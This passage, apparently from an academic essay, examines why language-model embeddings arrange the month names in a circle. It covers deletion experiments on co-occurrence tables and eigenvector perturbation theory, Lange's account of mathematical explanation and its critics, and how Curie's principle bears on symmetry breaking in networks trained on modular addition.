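To test by intervention what causes the circle, Karkada and colleagues altered the counts that seem most relevant, those between months. In the table for 25,000 words, they set all 144 entries that pair a month with a month, including itself, to zero, the value expected by chance. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions.

The months still formed a circle in the correct order, with "May" again left out when choosing the plane. The dot products between the months' vectors were also close to the deleted entries, so the rest of the table evidently contained enough information to restore them.

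The abstract gives "removing all sentences in which two months co-occur" as an example of such a change, but the experiment edits the table and leaves the text alone. A sentence that mentions both December and January may also mention snow, so deleting it would change how often each month appears near "snow", whereas editing the table leaves those counts intact.

They also computed the embeddings from the eigenvectors of the edited table instead of training a network on the altered data. This is a reasonable substitute for training word2vec, because the two methods gave similar analogy scores and similar components in the 2025 results. Still, the experiment edits a summary of the text and relies on a theory of training to predict what a network would have learned. It is strong evidence about what that theory implies, but weaker evidence about what causes the circle in a trained network.

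Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed from the training text every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". The resulting embeddings could still complete analogies that used the pair. This makes it more likely that the circle of months would also survive if sentences were actually deleted, though analogies are a different structure from a circle.

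To find out where the missing information came from, Karkada and colleagues repeated the calculation with much smaller tables. The twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, this time with "May" included. The top hundred seasonal words gave a very close reconstruction. With the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months came out in no clear order. Random words helped somewhat, but the reconstruction improved more slowly as more were added, and the error remained larger.

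The result with ten words is less impressive than it sounds because the selection of the seasonal words already used the order of the months. The words were chosen by how strongly their similarity to the months, taken in calendar order, rose and fell over the year. The experiment with 25,000 words is better evidence because it involved no such selection.

### Why the circle survives

Karkada and colleagues explain this robustness with a model in which the time of year is a latent variable, one that affects the text without appearing in the table. Each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

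P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

The function g has one peak, falls away on both sides and averages zero over the year. For "snow", tᵢ would be in winter. The model assumes that, at a given time of year, the appearance of one word makes another neither more nor less likely. Averaging over the year then gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K measures how far the seasonal curves of the two words overlap. The ratio of P(i, j) to chance depends only on the distance between the two favourite times, which is shift invariance. In this model the symmetry holds for all seasonal words, and the months are just twelve of them.

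The symmetry in the counts now follows from the model, but the model assumes symmetry in the seasons: every word has the same seasonal curve, and the peak times are evenly spaced. Real words differ in how seasonal they are, and months also appear together for reasons other than a shared season, as in "from December to January".

The shape of the seasonal curves helps explain why the slowest wave is the strongest, which the theorem leaves open. A curve with one symmetric peak a year has the once-a-year wave as its largest component. As long as the seasonal swings are mild, that wave is also the largest component of the table. If most seasonal words peaked twice a year, as "equinox" presumably does, the twice-a-year wave could be the largest, and January would be close to July. The ring in calendar order would therefore depend on a fact about the world, that most seasonal things happen once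 a year.

The robustness follows from how the eigenvalues grow. Each eigenvalue is a weighted sum of one word's entries with all N seasonal words, so it grows in proportion to N. The gaps between the eigenvalues of successive pairs of waves grow at the same rate. The block of entries between months always has 144 entries, and no entry in M* exceeds 2 in absolute value, so deleting the block is a change of size at most 24, however many words the vocabulary has.

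Weyl's theorem implies that no eigenvalue can move by more than the size of the change. The Davis–Kahan theorem implies that the eigenvectors can turn only by an angle of roughly the size of the change divided by the gap between eigenvalues. A sine and its matching cosine have no gap between them, so for them the bound applies to the plane they span, not to each vector separately. If the number of dimensions is fixed, the angle shrinks to zero as the vocabulary grows.

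The months also keep their relative positions when N is large. A small turn could still move them a lot, since they are only twelve of the N entries in each eigenvector, but the turn shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the months' entries shrink only in proportion to 1/√N.

Words also differ in ways unrelated to the season. In a second model, Karkada and colleagues add yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a word is singular or plural. Assuming that the season and the attributes affect co-occurrence independently, the waves for the season stay separate from the components for the attributes, so the circle remains. Neither model shows how many seasonal words a real vocabulary would need, which is why the deletion experiment matters.

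### The compass points with more words

The four compass points show the same effect in an example small enough to check by hand. With entries of 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.1 for opposites, both eigenvalues of the slow pair were 0.9. Raising only the entry for north and east, from 0.5 to 0.6, splits them into about 0.95 and 0.85, so the ring becomes an ellipse about 6 per cent longer than it is wide. In the full three dimensions, the distance between north and east falls from 1 to 0.89, and all the other distances stay the same.

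Suppose we add more words at each point, as "arctic" might go with "north", and each added word co-occurs with the others exactly as the compass word at its point does. The table below shows how the slow pair responds to the same increase of 0.1 for north and east, and to the deletion of all sixteen entries among the four compass words. For the deletion, the embedding keeps only the three strongest components.

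| Words at each point | Eigenvalue of the slow pair | Shift after raising one entry by 0.1 | Radius of the compass ring after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | about 0.05 | no ring |
| 2 | 1.8 | about 0.025 | 67% of the original |
| 10 | 9 | about 0.005 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | about 0.0005 | 99% |

If each compass point has only one word, deleting the co-occurrence entries between those words leaves nothing to build a ring from, but if each has a hundred, the four compass words keep their places because of how they co-occur with the other 396 words. "North" and "east" no longer have any recorded co-occurrences, but "north" still co-occurs with "arctic", which co-occurs with the words for the east as often as before.

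### Which counts make the difference

If an embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, as the propositions assume, the circle depends on the month-to-month counts. Changing the count for January and February then changes only the distance between those two months, as with north and east. If the embedding has far fewer dimensions than there are words, it keeps only patterns that many words share, so the circle depends on the seasonal structure of the whole vocabulary.

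Real models have far fewer dimensions than words. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 items, more than a hundred times its number of dimensions. If the account carries over to such models, their circles do not depend on the symmetry of the twelve-by-twelve table. The month-to-month counts would vary with the circle because the time of year affects both, but setting the counts by hand would not change the circle. The algebra of shift-invariant tables would still apply, but to the table for all seasonal words.

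The contrast between full and moderate dimension needs a qualification, because deleting every month-to-month entry breaks an assumption of the propositions. A vector's dot product with itself is its squared length. If January's entry with itself is zero, an exact fit requires a vector of length zero, which could not also fit January's entry with "snow". The edited table therefore has negative eigenvalues, and no assignment of one vector per word reproduces it. In the compass example with added words, the compass words keep their ring after the deletion even with as many dimensions as words. The claim that the circle depends on month-to-month counts at full dimension therefore holds for small edits but doesn't extend to complete deletion.

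The deletion also tests only half of the causal claim. It indicates that the circle can appear without the month-to-month counts, but it does not show that the circle depends on the wider seasonal structure. Testing that dependence requires the opposite edit, which keeps the month-to-month counts and removes the months' counts with all other words.

In the compass example, with a hundred words at each point, cutting the compass words off from the rest leaves them with a slow pair of eigenvalue 0.9, compared with about 89 for the other words. A three-dimensional embedding can't include the weaker pair, so all four compass words end up at the same point. With a dimension for every word, their ring is unchanged. The test with number words is similar to this edit because it left the months with only non-seasonal companions, and their order disappeared. But that test also lacked the month-to-month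 counts, so it can't separate the two influences.

The distortions at "May" and at the world wars occur where the counts in ordinary text depart from the symmetric pattern. This is some evidence, but it is uncontrolled and correlational, and it concerns individual words rather than the seasonal structure as a whole.

One could test the role of training by replacing each month name in the text with one drawn at random, then training a new model. All the months would have the same statistics, so any remaining circle could not come from the text. A more selective version would randomise month names only in passages that mention a single month. This would preserve how often each pair of months appears together but remove the months' links with words like "snow" and "beach". If the circle depends on the seasonal structure of the vocabulary, a model with far fewer dimensions than words should then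 lose most of it, even though the months still appear together in the usual cyclic pattern.

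## Explanation by mathematical constraint

Randomising the month names would test whether the circle depends on the text. No such experiment could test the theorem that a shift-invariant table has waves as its components, because the theorem holds whatever the text contains. If the theorem helps to explain the circle, it must do so without being one of its causes.

In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Marc Lange (2013) argued that some explanations of physical facts work by showing that the fact was inevitable, in a stronger sense than causal laws could make it, rather than by describing causes.

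### Strawberries and bridges

A mother tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three.

On Woodward's account, the number of strawberries is also a cause of her failure, since with 24 she would have succeeded. Lange accepts this, but argues that the explanation would be just as good if we ignored the number's status as a cause, because the number matters by making success mathematically impossible. An explanation can therefore mention causes without being causal. It can also be causal without mentioning a cause. "It kept moving at the same speed because no force acted on it" mentions no cause, since the absence of a force isn't an event, but it still explains by describing how causes work.

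An explanation can require mathematics without being mathematical in Lange's sense. For example, physicists explain the strength of the electric field near a long charged wire by integrating the contributions from every part of the wire. This explanation is causal because it describes how charges produce a field.

Lange's next example is the seven bridges of eighteenth-century Königsberg, which connected four pieces of land. Nobody ever managed a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. On such a walk, a walker who reaches a piece of land by one bridge must leave by another, so the bridges at each piece of land pair off, except where the walk starts and ends. Such a walk is therefore possible only if at most two pieces of land have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four did, since one had five and the others had three each.

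One could object that this explanation relies on causal facts, since physics, not mathematics, keeps bridges from vanishing when people walk over other bridges. Lange replies that anyone who asks why nobody has crossed the bridges already means bridges that stay in place. If one had collapsed halfway through someone's walk, the walk wouldn't have counted as an attempt. Because the fixed arrangement is part of the question, the answer doesn't need it as an extra causal premise.

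### The double pendulum

Lange also allows a mathematical explanation to include a law of nature. One example is a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the weight of another and both swing in a single vertical plane. The angle of the upper arm is α and the angle of the lower arm is β. The double pendulum will stay at rest if placed in any of four positions, because each arm can point straight down or straight up.

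To explain this causally, we calculate the potential energy. If the weights have masses m and M, the arms have lengths L and K, and g is the strength of gravity, then

U(α, β) = −mgL cos α − Mg(L cos α + K cos β)

The pendulum stays at rest where U is flat in both directions, which happens when sin α and sin β are both zero. This gives the four positions.

The mathematical explanation ignores gravity. Each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so the possible positions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. We can treat the potential energy as the height of a landscape on that surface. In any smooth landscape on a torus with ordinary hills, hollows and passes,

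minima − saddles + maxima = 0

There must be a lowest point and a highest point, so there are at least two saddles and at least four flat points in total. The argument also applies to a double pendulum with springs or unevenly weighted arms, although its resting positions will be different.

The argument does rely on one case of Newton's second law, that a system stays at rest where the net force on each part is zero. According to Lange, this doesn't make the explanation causal, because the second law describes a framework within which every force must act. If gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the second law would still have held. The second law is less necessary than a truth of mathematics but more necessary than the law of gravity.

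Lange's 2017 book, *Because Without Cause*, extends the idea to a wider class that he calls explanations by constraint. *Explanations by Constraint* (Lange, 2023) gives a test for constraints. A set of truths is stable if all of them would still have been true under every supposition consistent with the whole set. The laws of nature together form a stable set. If a set that leaves out some of the laws is also stable, its members are constraints. Physicists often treat the conservation of energy as a constraint. It may be true that nobody can walk round Lange's block today without passing a cat, but this is not a constraint, because a loud noise would have driven the cats away.

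Which sets are stable depends on the field, because researchers in different fields are interested in different ranges of suppositions. In linguistics, for example, a merger occurs when two sounds become one, so that words that used to differ now sound alike. Linguists generally hold that speakers cannot undo a complete merger. Children learn the language from present speech, which contains no trace of which words used to have which sound. We can explain why a merger has lasted without examining each cause of language change, because any cause would have to operate on the language as it is now.

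### Cicadas, sticks and the choice of question

Some cicadas emerge only every 13 or 17 years, and both numbers are prime. One proposed explanation is that prime cycles help cicadas avoid predators that also have cycles. A predator with a four-year cycle can be present every time a 12-year cicada emerges, but it would coincide with a 13-year cicada only once every 52 years.

Lange holds that the explanation of why cicadas have prime-numbered life cycles is causal, because it describes natural selection. Predators ate more of the cicadas with other cycles, so those cicadas left fewer offspring. Other philosophers had offered this as a mathematical explanation of a biological fact, but Lange thinks only a narrower question has a mathematical answer, namely why cicadas with prime cycles meet periodic predators less often. He treats the hexagonal cells of honeycombs the same way. He does not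 count a whole explanation as mathematical just because one part of it is, since too many ordinary explanations would then qualify.

Another of Lange's examples, from the philosopher Peter Lipton, is closer to the case of the months because it starts from a symmetry. If we throw a bunch of sticks into the air and photograph them as they tumble, more of them will be nearly horizontal than nearly vertical, because a stick can be horizontal in many ways but vertical in only two. This holds only if the throw and the air favour no direction. If someone asks why a throw that favours no direction has such an uneven result, the answer is mathematical. If they ask only why most of the sticks are near the horizontal, the answer is partly causal, because it includes the fact that the throw favoured no direction. Lange thinks people find the example hard to classify because Lipton didn't make clear which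 question he was asking.

### Applying this to the months

A proof answers the matrix question of why the components of any shift-invariant matrix on a cycle are sines and cosines. Strictly, this explanation falls outside Lange's theory, which covers explanations of physical facts and not those within mathematics. But we can ask a closely related question about a physical fact. Why does a table of counts from a particular body of text have sines and cosines as its components, given that the counts are shift invariant? The answer is mathematical in the same way as the answer about the strawberries.

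The single-model question, "Why does Gemma 2 2B place the months on a circle?", is more like the one about cicadas. Its answer describes how the model came to be that way, with training in place of natural selection, and the theorem is one part of that answer. If we ask only why the best fit to these statistics in a few dimensions places the months on a circle, the answer is mathematical. To turn the question about Gemma into this narrower one, we would have to include the assumptions that the model was trained to fit these statistics and that training succeeded. The same is true of the regularity question.

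Anyone who asks why language models have circles is arguably already asking about networks that have learned from text, because a network with its initial random weights isn't a language model. In the same way, a walk interrupted by a collapsing bridge isn't a crossing.

Lange's comparison of two double pendulums strengthens this case on the regularity question. One pendulum is simple, and the other has springs and uneven weights. We could calculate the resting positions of each from the forces on it, but then it would look like a coincidence that both have at least four. The torus argument shows that it isn't a coincidence. Similarly, if we had only separate training histories for GPT-2 and Gemma, we might think it a coincidence that both represent the months in a ring.

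However, even if learning from text is part of what a language model is, learning from text in which the months are cyclic is not, since a model trained only on computer code is still a language model. Lange needs to exclude arguments that rely on such facts, and he gives an example. Suppose someone says that planets have elliptical orbits because the distances from each point of an orbit to two fixed points add up to a constant, and any such curve is an ellipse. The mathematics is correct, but the argument doesn't explain the orbits, because the fact about distances is neither more necessary than a causal law nor part of what we mean by a planet's orbit. The argument that the months lie on a circle because their coordinates are a sine and a cosine fails for the same reason.

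The argument about coincidence is also weaker than it looks, because causal explanations can remove coincidences too. Lange mentions that more boys than girls were born in London in each of 82 successive years. A list of the causes of every birth would make this look like a huge coincidence, but R. A. Fisher's evolutionary explanation shows that it is not, and Lange classes explanations by natural selection as causal. GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B all learned to predict the next word from large amounts of human writing. This shared training might be enough to explain why they all have the ring.

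### Is the training rule like Newton's second law?

A defender of the mathematical reading could instead treat the training rule as part of the framework, as Lange treats Newton's second law. In the equations for word2vec, each training step moves the vectors by amounts that depend on the co-occurrence table, whatever the text is. The table would then correspond to the forces on the pendulum, and the training rule to the second law, which describes how any force acts.

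Engineers choose the training rule and the starting weights, and Saxe and colleagues found that the starting weights also affect the representation. Under Lange's test, a rule that people could easily have chosen differently is more like the cats on the block than like Newton's second law.

Lange's later work leaves some room for a reply, because a fact that is a constraint in one field may be an accident in another. Linguists don't study why people have two biological parents, so for their purposes this fact constrains which words for relatives a language could have. Researchers who only compare different texts might treat a fixed training rule the same way. But interpretability researchers also study how changes in training affect representations, so for the field as a whole the rule isn't fixed.

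Even if the training rule had the status of Newton's second law, the explanation would not be mathematical. The argument about the torus uses the second law but nothing about particular forces. The argument about the months needs the table to be shift invariant and co-occurrence to fall off with distance in a suitable way. Lange says that an explanation in terms of forces must go beyond the second law and describe at least the relevant features of the forces, such as the way gravity weakens with distance. The symmetry and the kernel are relevant features of the text in this sense. To be a real analogue of the pendulum, the circle of months would have to appear whatever the text was like, and it does not.

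Training has a constraint similar to the linguists' constraint on mergers. No training rule could recover the calendar order from a text with randomised month names, except by luck, just as no child could learn which words had which sound before a merger. This would explain why a model had no calendar ring, but not why a model has one. Most of Lange's examples also concern failures, such as failing to share the strawberries, cross the bridges, or untie a trefoil knot.

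### A theorem that does not mention training

Training causes much of the difficulty, but a 2023 result by Marchetti and colleagues doesn't involve it. They proved that, under certain conditions, a network that is invariant to a finite group must have weights that recover the group's Fourier transform. A network is invariant if its output stays the same when any operation in the group acts on the input. For the shifts of a cycle, the Fourier transform breaks a pattern down into waves, so the weights have to be waves.

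A small example, not taken from their proof, shows how invariance alone can force this. Suppose the input x is a list of twelve numbers, such as a town's rainfall in each month. The network computes two weighted sums of them, using the weights a and b, then squares the sums and adds them:

output = (a·x)² + (b·x)²

Now suppose that moving the rainfall one month later never changes the output, for any rainfall x. If we multiply out the squares, each pair of months i and j contributes Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, where Qᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ. The output can stay the same for every x only if the shift leaves the table Q unchanged, which means that Q has waves as its eigenvectors. Q is built from only two lists of weights, so at most two of its eigenvalues are nonzero. Therefore a and b are waves of the same frequency and size, a quarter of a cycle apart, unless they consist only of the constant pattern and the alternating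 one.

The explanation doesn't depend on how the network got its weights, which an engineer could have written by hand. We can also naturally include the invariance in the question, by asking why shift-invariant networks of this design have waves as weights. Of the explanations in this subject, this one most clearly meets Lange's conditions. Why a particular network is invariant is a separate question with a causal answer, since someone either built the invariance in or trained the network until it appeared.

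The theorem does not apply to the circle of months, though, because it concerns a symmetry of the network's output. A good language model's output shouldn't be invariant to shifting the months. If we replace "December" with "January" in a sentence about Christmas, the model's predictions should change.

### What approximate symmetry does to necessity

Twenty-three is exactly indivisible by three, whereas the months' table is only roughly shift invariant. A theorem that assumes exact symmetry implies nothing about such a table, so the components of the real table did not have to be waves.

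The theorems of Weyl and of Davis and Kahan fill part of this gap. They imply that if a table is close enough to a symmetric one, its leading components are close to waves. This conclusion is as necessary as the original result but weaker, and the eigenvalues that Storan and colleagues reported for text8 show roughly how much weaker. The leading pair are 2.17 and 1.59, and exact symmetry would make them equal. By Weyl's theorem, any symmetric table with the ring as its leading pair must differ from the real one by at least 0.29, half the distance between the two values. The next eigenvalue is 0.88, which is 1.0 below their midpoint. The Davis–Kahan theorem then allows the plane of the ring to tilt by up to about 17 degrees, the angle whose sine is 0.29 divided by 1.0. The allowed tilt could be larger, because 0.29 is only the minimum departure from symmetry.

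It may be better to explain something less exact than a circle, such as the order of the months around the ring. Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, point out that cracking the Königsberg bridges or moving them a few centimetres would make no difference. Euler's argument depends only on which pieces of land each bridge connects. The order of the months also survives small shifts. Neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart on an exact ring, so the order stays the same as long as each month is less than 15 degrees from its place. A nearly symmetric table with a suitable kernel can therefore make calendar order necessary, even though it cannot make an exact circle necessary.

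### Are these causal explanations in disguise?

Jha and colleagues raise the point about bridges while arguing that Lange's mathematical explanations are really causal. In their view, the necessity comes from causal facts that he has moved into the question.

They begin with an inconsistency in how Lange classifies two explanations. At any moment, two opposite points on the equator have the same temperature. To see why, take the temperature at one point minus the temperature at the opposite point, and follow this difference halfway round the Earth. It ends with the opposite sign, so if temperature varies continuously, the difference must be zero somewhere on the way. In his book, Lange counts this as a mathematical explanation. He also discusses the bell-shaped concentration curve of a gas spreading out from a point. John Herschel derived the curve from the symmetry of the spreading, which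 favours no direction. Lange calls this explanation causal because the symmetry comes from the motion of the particles and the laws they obey.

Jha and colleagues see no relevant difference. The continuity of temperature also depends on physical processes and can fail. For example, temperature can jump at the boundary between a liquid and its vapour, and the proof does not work without continuity. They conclude that both explanations are causal.

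The gas is the example closest to the months, because in both cases a symmetry that has its own causes leads to a definite mathematical shape. The symmetry of the text comes from how people write over the year, much as the symmetry of the gas comes from how its particles move. So by Lange's standard, "the months form a circle because they are cyclic in the text" is a causal explanation.

Jha and colleagues also object to Lange's pendulum example. They argued in 2022 that his claim is false for some double pendulums, because the energy landscape may include a saddle with three valleys instead of two, which counts twice in the formula for the torus. A landscape with one minimum, one maximum and one such saddle therefore satisfies the formula with only three flat points. Restricting the claim to landscapes without such saddles would bring back causal information, because whether a pendulum's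 landscape has one depends on the forces on it. The theorem about the months has a similar weakness, because its extra condition on the kernel is a fact about how people write.

Their other argument is that narrowing the question leaves nothing physical to explain. They ask why 23 is not divisible by three, then why nobody can divide 23 objects into three equal collections, and finally why nobody can share 23 strawberries equally among three children. They think the last question is still about the arithmetical fact, with only the strawberries and children added. If answering it counts as explaining a physical fact by mathematics, then so does calculating the electric field once the question includes everything about the charges. Lange therefore has to count nearly every application of mathematics as an explanation of this kind, or none.

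Lange could reply with an argument from his 2018 answer to other critics, which Jha and colleagues quote. When E follows from C by a mathematical proof, the question "Why is it the case that if C, then E?" has a mathematical answer in a suitable context, because the conditional is mathematically necessary. He acknowledges that this changes what is being explained from E to the conditional, so he can agree that E has a causal explanation. He can also point out that he had already described the label "distinctively mathematical" in 2013 as partly a matter of degree and context.

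This reply isn't enough to defend the mathematical reading. For the months, the necessary truth is a conditional. If the table is shift invariant, its kernel falls off suitably with distance, and an embedding fits it well in a few dimensions, then the months form a ring. Those conditions might not have held, so the ring itself isn't necessary. "The circle had to appear" is true only if we add "given text like this and training that fits it".

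The charge of triviality is weaker against the symmetry explanation than against the strawberry example. Everyone knows that 23 is not divisible by three, but researchers had seen the circles before they had a proof connecting them with shift-invariant text, and the same algebra covers the circle of fifths in Bach. Still, a conditional can be informative without being evidence for a special kind of explanation, since the electric field calculation is also informative and Lange calls it causal.

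### Combining the two kinds of explanation

We may not have to choose between causal and mathematical explanations. Andersen (2015) argues in *Complements, not competitors* that once we describe precisely what we want to explain, we find a group of closely related explanations of both kinds that support one another. Andersen's example is the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. A biologist can pick a group of animals and find that the equations hold for it, which gives causal explanations. A theorist can instead start with the equations, work out what must be true of any system that satisfies them, and only then look for such systems. This second approach gives explanations that are mathematical on Andersen's extended version of Lange's account.

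Engels and colleagues began with particular models and found the circles in them. Storan and colleagues worked in the other direction. They proved what must hold for any table with a given symmetry, then looked for tables that had it, and found an approximate case in the chords of Bach's chorales. They knew from the theorem which shapes to look for, but they could show that the symmetry was there only by counting the chords.

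*A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws* (Andersen, 2017), a review of Lange's book, goes further and denies that a law simply is or isn't a constraint. Lange thinks physicists might discover which of their principles are constraints. Andersen compares laws to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that we can see as pointing either out of the page or into it. The lines don't settle which is right, although the surrounding picture may. Similarly, a law can be a constraint in one theoretical setting and a consequence of other laws in another.

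This fits how researchers treat the training rule. In their analysis of the months, Karkada and colleagues keep the rule fixed and ask what different tables would produce, so the rule is part of the framework. Saxe and colleagues keep the data fixed and change the starting weights, so those weights are among the causes they study. On Andersen's view, neither treatment is the correct one in general. But even if a researcher treats the rule as a constraint, the symmetry of the text still needs its own explanation.

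Kasirzadeh had already argued that causal explanations are not enough for machine learning, though the argument was about decisions, not internal representations. *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) describes an imaginary case in which an algorithm rejects a job applicant called Nora. Most methods for explaining such decisions look for the features of her application that led to the rejection. Kasirzadeh argues that a full explanation also includes mathematical, statistical and optimality facts about the algorithm. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) develops this argument, claiming that an algorithm's mathematical design provides mathematical explanations of its outputs. For example, the choice of loss function affects which predictions the algorithm makes.

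This is a broader claim than Lange's. Kasirzadeh supports it partly by noting that different mathematical assumptions would have produced a different decision. But a designer chose those assumptions and could have chosen others, whereas no designer's choice could change the components of a shift-invariant table. On Woodward's account, the choice of assumptions is therefore a cause of Nora's rejection. By Lange's standard, an explanation that cites that choice is causal, even if it contains much mathematics.

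## Symmetric data, random starting weights and the choice of frequency

If the symmetry of the text is a cause of the circle, we can apply a principle from physics about how much of a cause's symmetry carries over to its effects. For training, the principle implies that the symmetry of the data carries over to the whole range of networks that training could produce, but not necessarily to any one of them.

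### Curie's principle

In 1894 the physicist Pierre Curie proposed that the symmetries of causes reappear in their effects. It follows that if an effect lacks some symmetry, at least one of its causes must lack it too. But an effect can be more symmetric than its causes, as when an irregular stone dropped into a pond makes nearly circular ripples.

The modern version is more precise. Let T be a change such as a rotation or a relabelling, let x be a starting state, and let F(x) be the state that develops from it. The law is symmetric if it makes no difference whether we apply the change before or after the development:

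F(Tx) = T F(x)

If the starting state is also symmetric (Tx = x), then T F(x) = F(Tx) = F(x), so the final state is symmetric.

Philosophers disagree about whether Curie's principle is trivial or false. John Norton argues in *Curie's Truism* (2016) that the principle is a tautology until we decide which parts of a science count as causes and which as effects, and that whether it then holds depends on how we decide. Bryan Roberts, in *The Simple Failure of Curie's Principle* (2013), gives a counterexample that uses time reversal, which keeps positions the same and reverses velocities. A weight on the end of a compressed spring is held still and then released. At the moment of release nothing is moving, so time reversal leaves the state unchanged, and the law of the spring holds equally in both directions of time. A moment later the weight is moving, so time reversal would change its state.

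The short proof doesn't cover this case, because a law's time-reversal symmetry relates a state's future to its past and doesn't satisfy F(Tx) = T F(x). The symmetries that matter for learned representations relabel months or numbers and leave time unchanged, so Norton's complaint affects them but Roberts's counterexample doesn't.

Symmetric causes can seem to have asymmetric effects. A thin, round, vertical rod stays straight under a light load on its top, but past a certain load it buckles to one side, although neither the rod nor the load seems to single out a direction. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. Even then, a perfect rod under a perfectly centred load would stay straight, as the principle requires, but that state is unstable, so the slightest bend or draught is enough to make the rod buckle. The asymmetry was in the causes from the beginning but was too small to notice. If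 the disturbances come equally often from all sides, many such rods will buckle equally often in every direction.

### What inherits the symmetry of the data

A network whose weights are all zero is like the perfect rod. For the networks discussed below, the loss has no slope at that point, so training would never change the weights. Engineers instead start from random weights, which have no exact symmetry, so we can't expect a trained network to have all the symmetries of its data.

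Training from a random start defines a probability distribution over trained networks, and this distribution inherits a symmetry of the data if two conditions hold.

The learning rule must give the same result whether the weights are relabelled before training or after it. Gradient descent satisfies this condition if relabelling leaves the loss unchanged, because the slope of the loss is then relabelled in the same way as the weights. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same proportion at each step, also satisfies it. So does the widely used optimiser Adam, which applies one formula to each weight separately, although Adam would fail the condition for a symmetry that mixes weights, such as a rotation. If training goes through the examples in random order, a relabelled order must be as likely as the original.

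The other condition is that a relabelled set of starting weights is as likely as the original set. Drawing every weight independently from the same distribution satisfies this condition. When both conditions hold, each trained network is as likely as its relabelled version.

Suppose the months' table were exactly shift invariant. Shifting the labels by one month would turn the ring by 30 degrees, so a run would be as likely to put January at a given angle as February. Each run breaks the symmetry by giving January a definite angle, but the dot products between months are the same in every run, because in the equations for word2vec each wave grows to a size that depends only on its eigenvalue. This fits what Saxe and colleagues found for small random starting weights.

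If the embedding had only one dimension, the best fit would keep a single wave from the slowest pair, and every wave of that frequency would fit equally well. Depending on the starting weights, one run might put January and July at opposite ends of a line, and another might put April and October there. The distribution over runs would still be symmetric, but no run would contain a ring.

### A task that treats all frequencies alike

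Researchers have studied symmetry breaking most closely in modular addition, the task of computing (a + b) mod p, which is the remainder when we divide a + b by a prime number p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. Small networks often learn this task by giving the numbers wave-shaped weights, which place the numbers on circles and turn addition into rotation.

Modular addition has a symmetry that the calendar text lacks. If we multiply every number by the same nonzero factor c, every correct sum stays correct. When p = 7, for example, doubling turns 5 + 4 = 2 into 3 + 1 = 4, which is also true. A wave of frequency k gives the number a the value cos(2πka/p), and replacing a with ca turns it into a wave of frequency ck. With p = 7 there are three distinct frequencies, 1, 2 and 3, because k and 7 − k give the same cosine. Doubling turns frequency 1 into 2, 2 into 4 (equivalent to 3), and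 3 into 6 (equivalent to 1).

When p is prime, multiplying by a suitable factor mod p turns any nonzero frequency into any other. With p = 7, the numbers run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 around the circle for frequency 1 and 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 around the circle for frequency 2. Nothing in the task favors one circle over the other, so if training meets the two conditions, every nonzero frequency must be equally common over many training runs.

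The case of months is different because the kernel isn't constant. Multiplying each month's number by 5 preserves all calendar sums, but it puts neighbouring months five apart, and months five apart co-occur less often.

The argument assumes that the network trains on all p² sums. If researchers hold some back for testing, the remaining sums are usually not symmetric, so the split may be another source of asymmetry. The argument also assumes a neutral input encoding, such as a list of p numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in the position for a.

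### How the starting weights determine the frequency

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 512 neurons on all 529 sums for p = 23. Each neuron has an input weight for each number and an output weight for each possible answer. It adds the input weights for a and b, replaces a negative sum with zero, and multiplies each output weight by the result. The network adds these products across neurons to score each answer.

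After training, each neuron's input weights formed a cosine wave of one frequency, and its output weights formed a wave of the same frequency. If the input wave had phase φ, the output wave had phase 2φ.

Before training, a neuron's random weights are a mixture of all eleven frequencies. For each frequency, let α be its strength in the input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D its misalignment, the difference between the output phase and twice the input phase. While the weights are small, these quantities obey

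dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D
dβ/dt = pα² cos D
dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

He and colleagues derived these equations for neurons that square their input, which are easier to analyse than neurons that cut off negative values. The equations are the same for every frequency, so only the starting values of α, β and D can make one frequency outgrow another.

A small head start is enough. Take a frequency that is already aligned, so that D = 0, and let α be √2 times β. The equations then reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ², with the solution

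β(t) = β₀ / (1 − 2pβ₀t)

Suppose one frequency starts 10 per cent stronger than another. By the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold, so the first is now eleven times as strong. Starting weights therefore matter much more here than in word2vec, where two waves with equal eigenvalues end up the same size and a head start only makes one of them appear sooner.

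He et al. call the process a lottery, in which each frequency's ticket consists of its starting strength and misalignment. They proved that if all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate, with high probability. When they varied the starting strength and misalignment, stronger and better-aligned starts led to larger values of β after 10,000 steps.

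Because the task is symmetric, we can also work out exactly how a particular change to the starting weights would affect the trained network. Suppose we give each number *a* the starting weights that 2*a* had, for both inputs and answers, and train on the full set of sums at every step. Training will produce the original trained network with its weights rearranged in the same way, so a neuron that had frequency 1 will have frequency 2. On Woodward's account, the starting weights are therefore a cause of the neuron's frequency.

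### Symmetry across the neurons of one network

Together, the 512 neurons covered all eleven frequencies, with evenly spread phases and nearly equal strengths. So a wide network can recover most of the symmetry that its individual neurons lack, just as a large group of rods can buckle in every direction even though each rod buckles in only one.

A narrow network may not learn every frequency. If eleven neurons each ended up with one of eleven frequencies independently and with equal probability, about four frequencies would be missing on average. The missing frequencies would differ from run to run, so the symmetry would be visible only across many runs.

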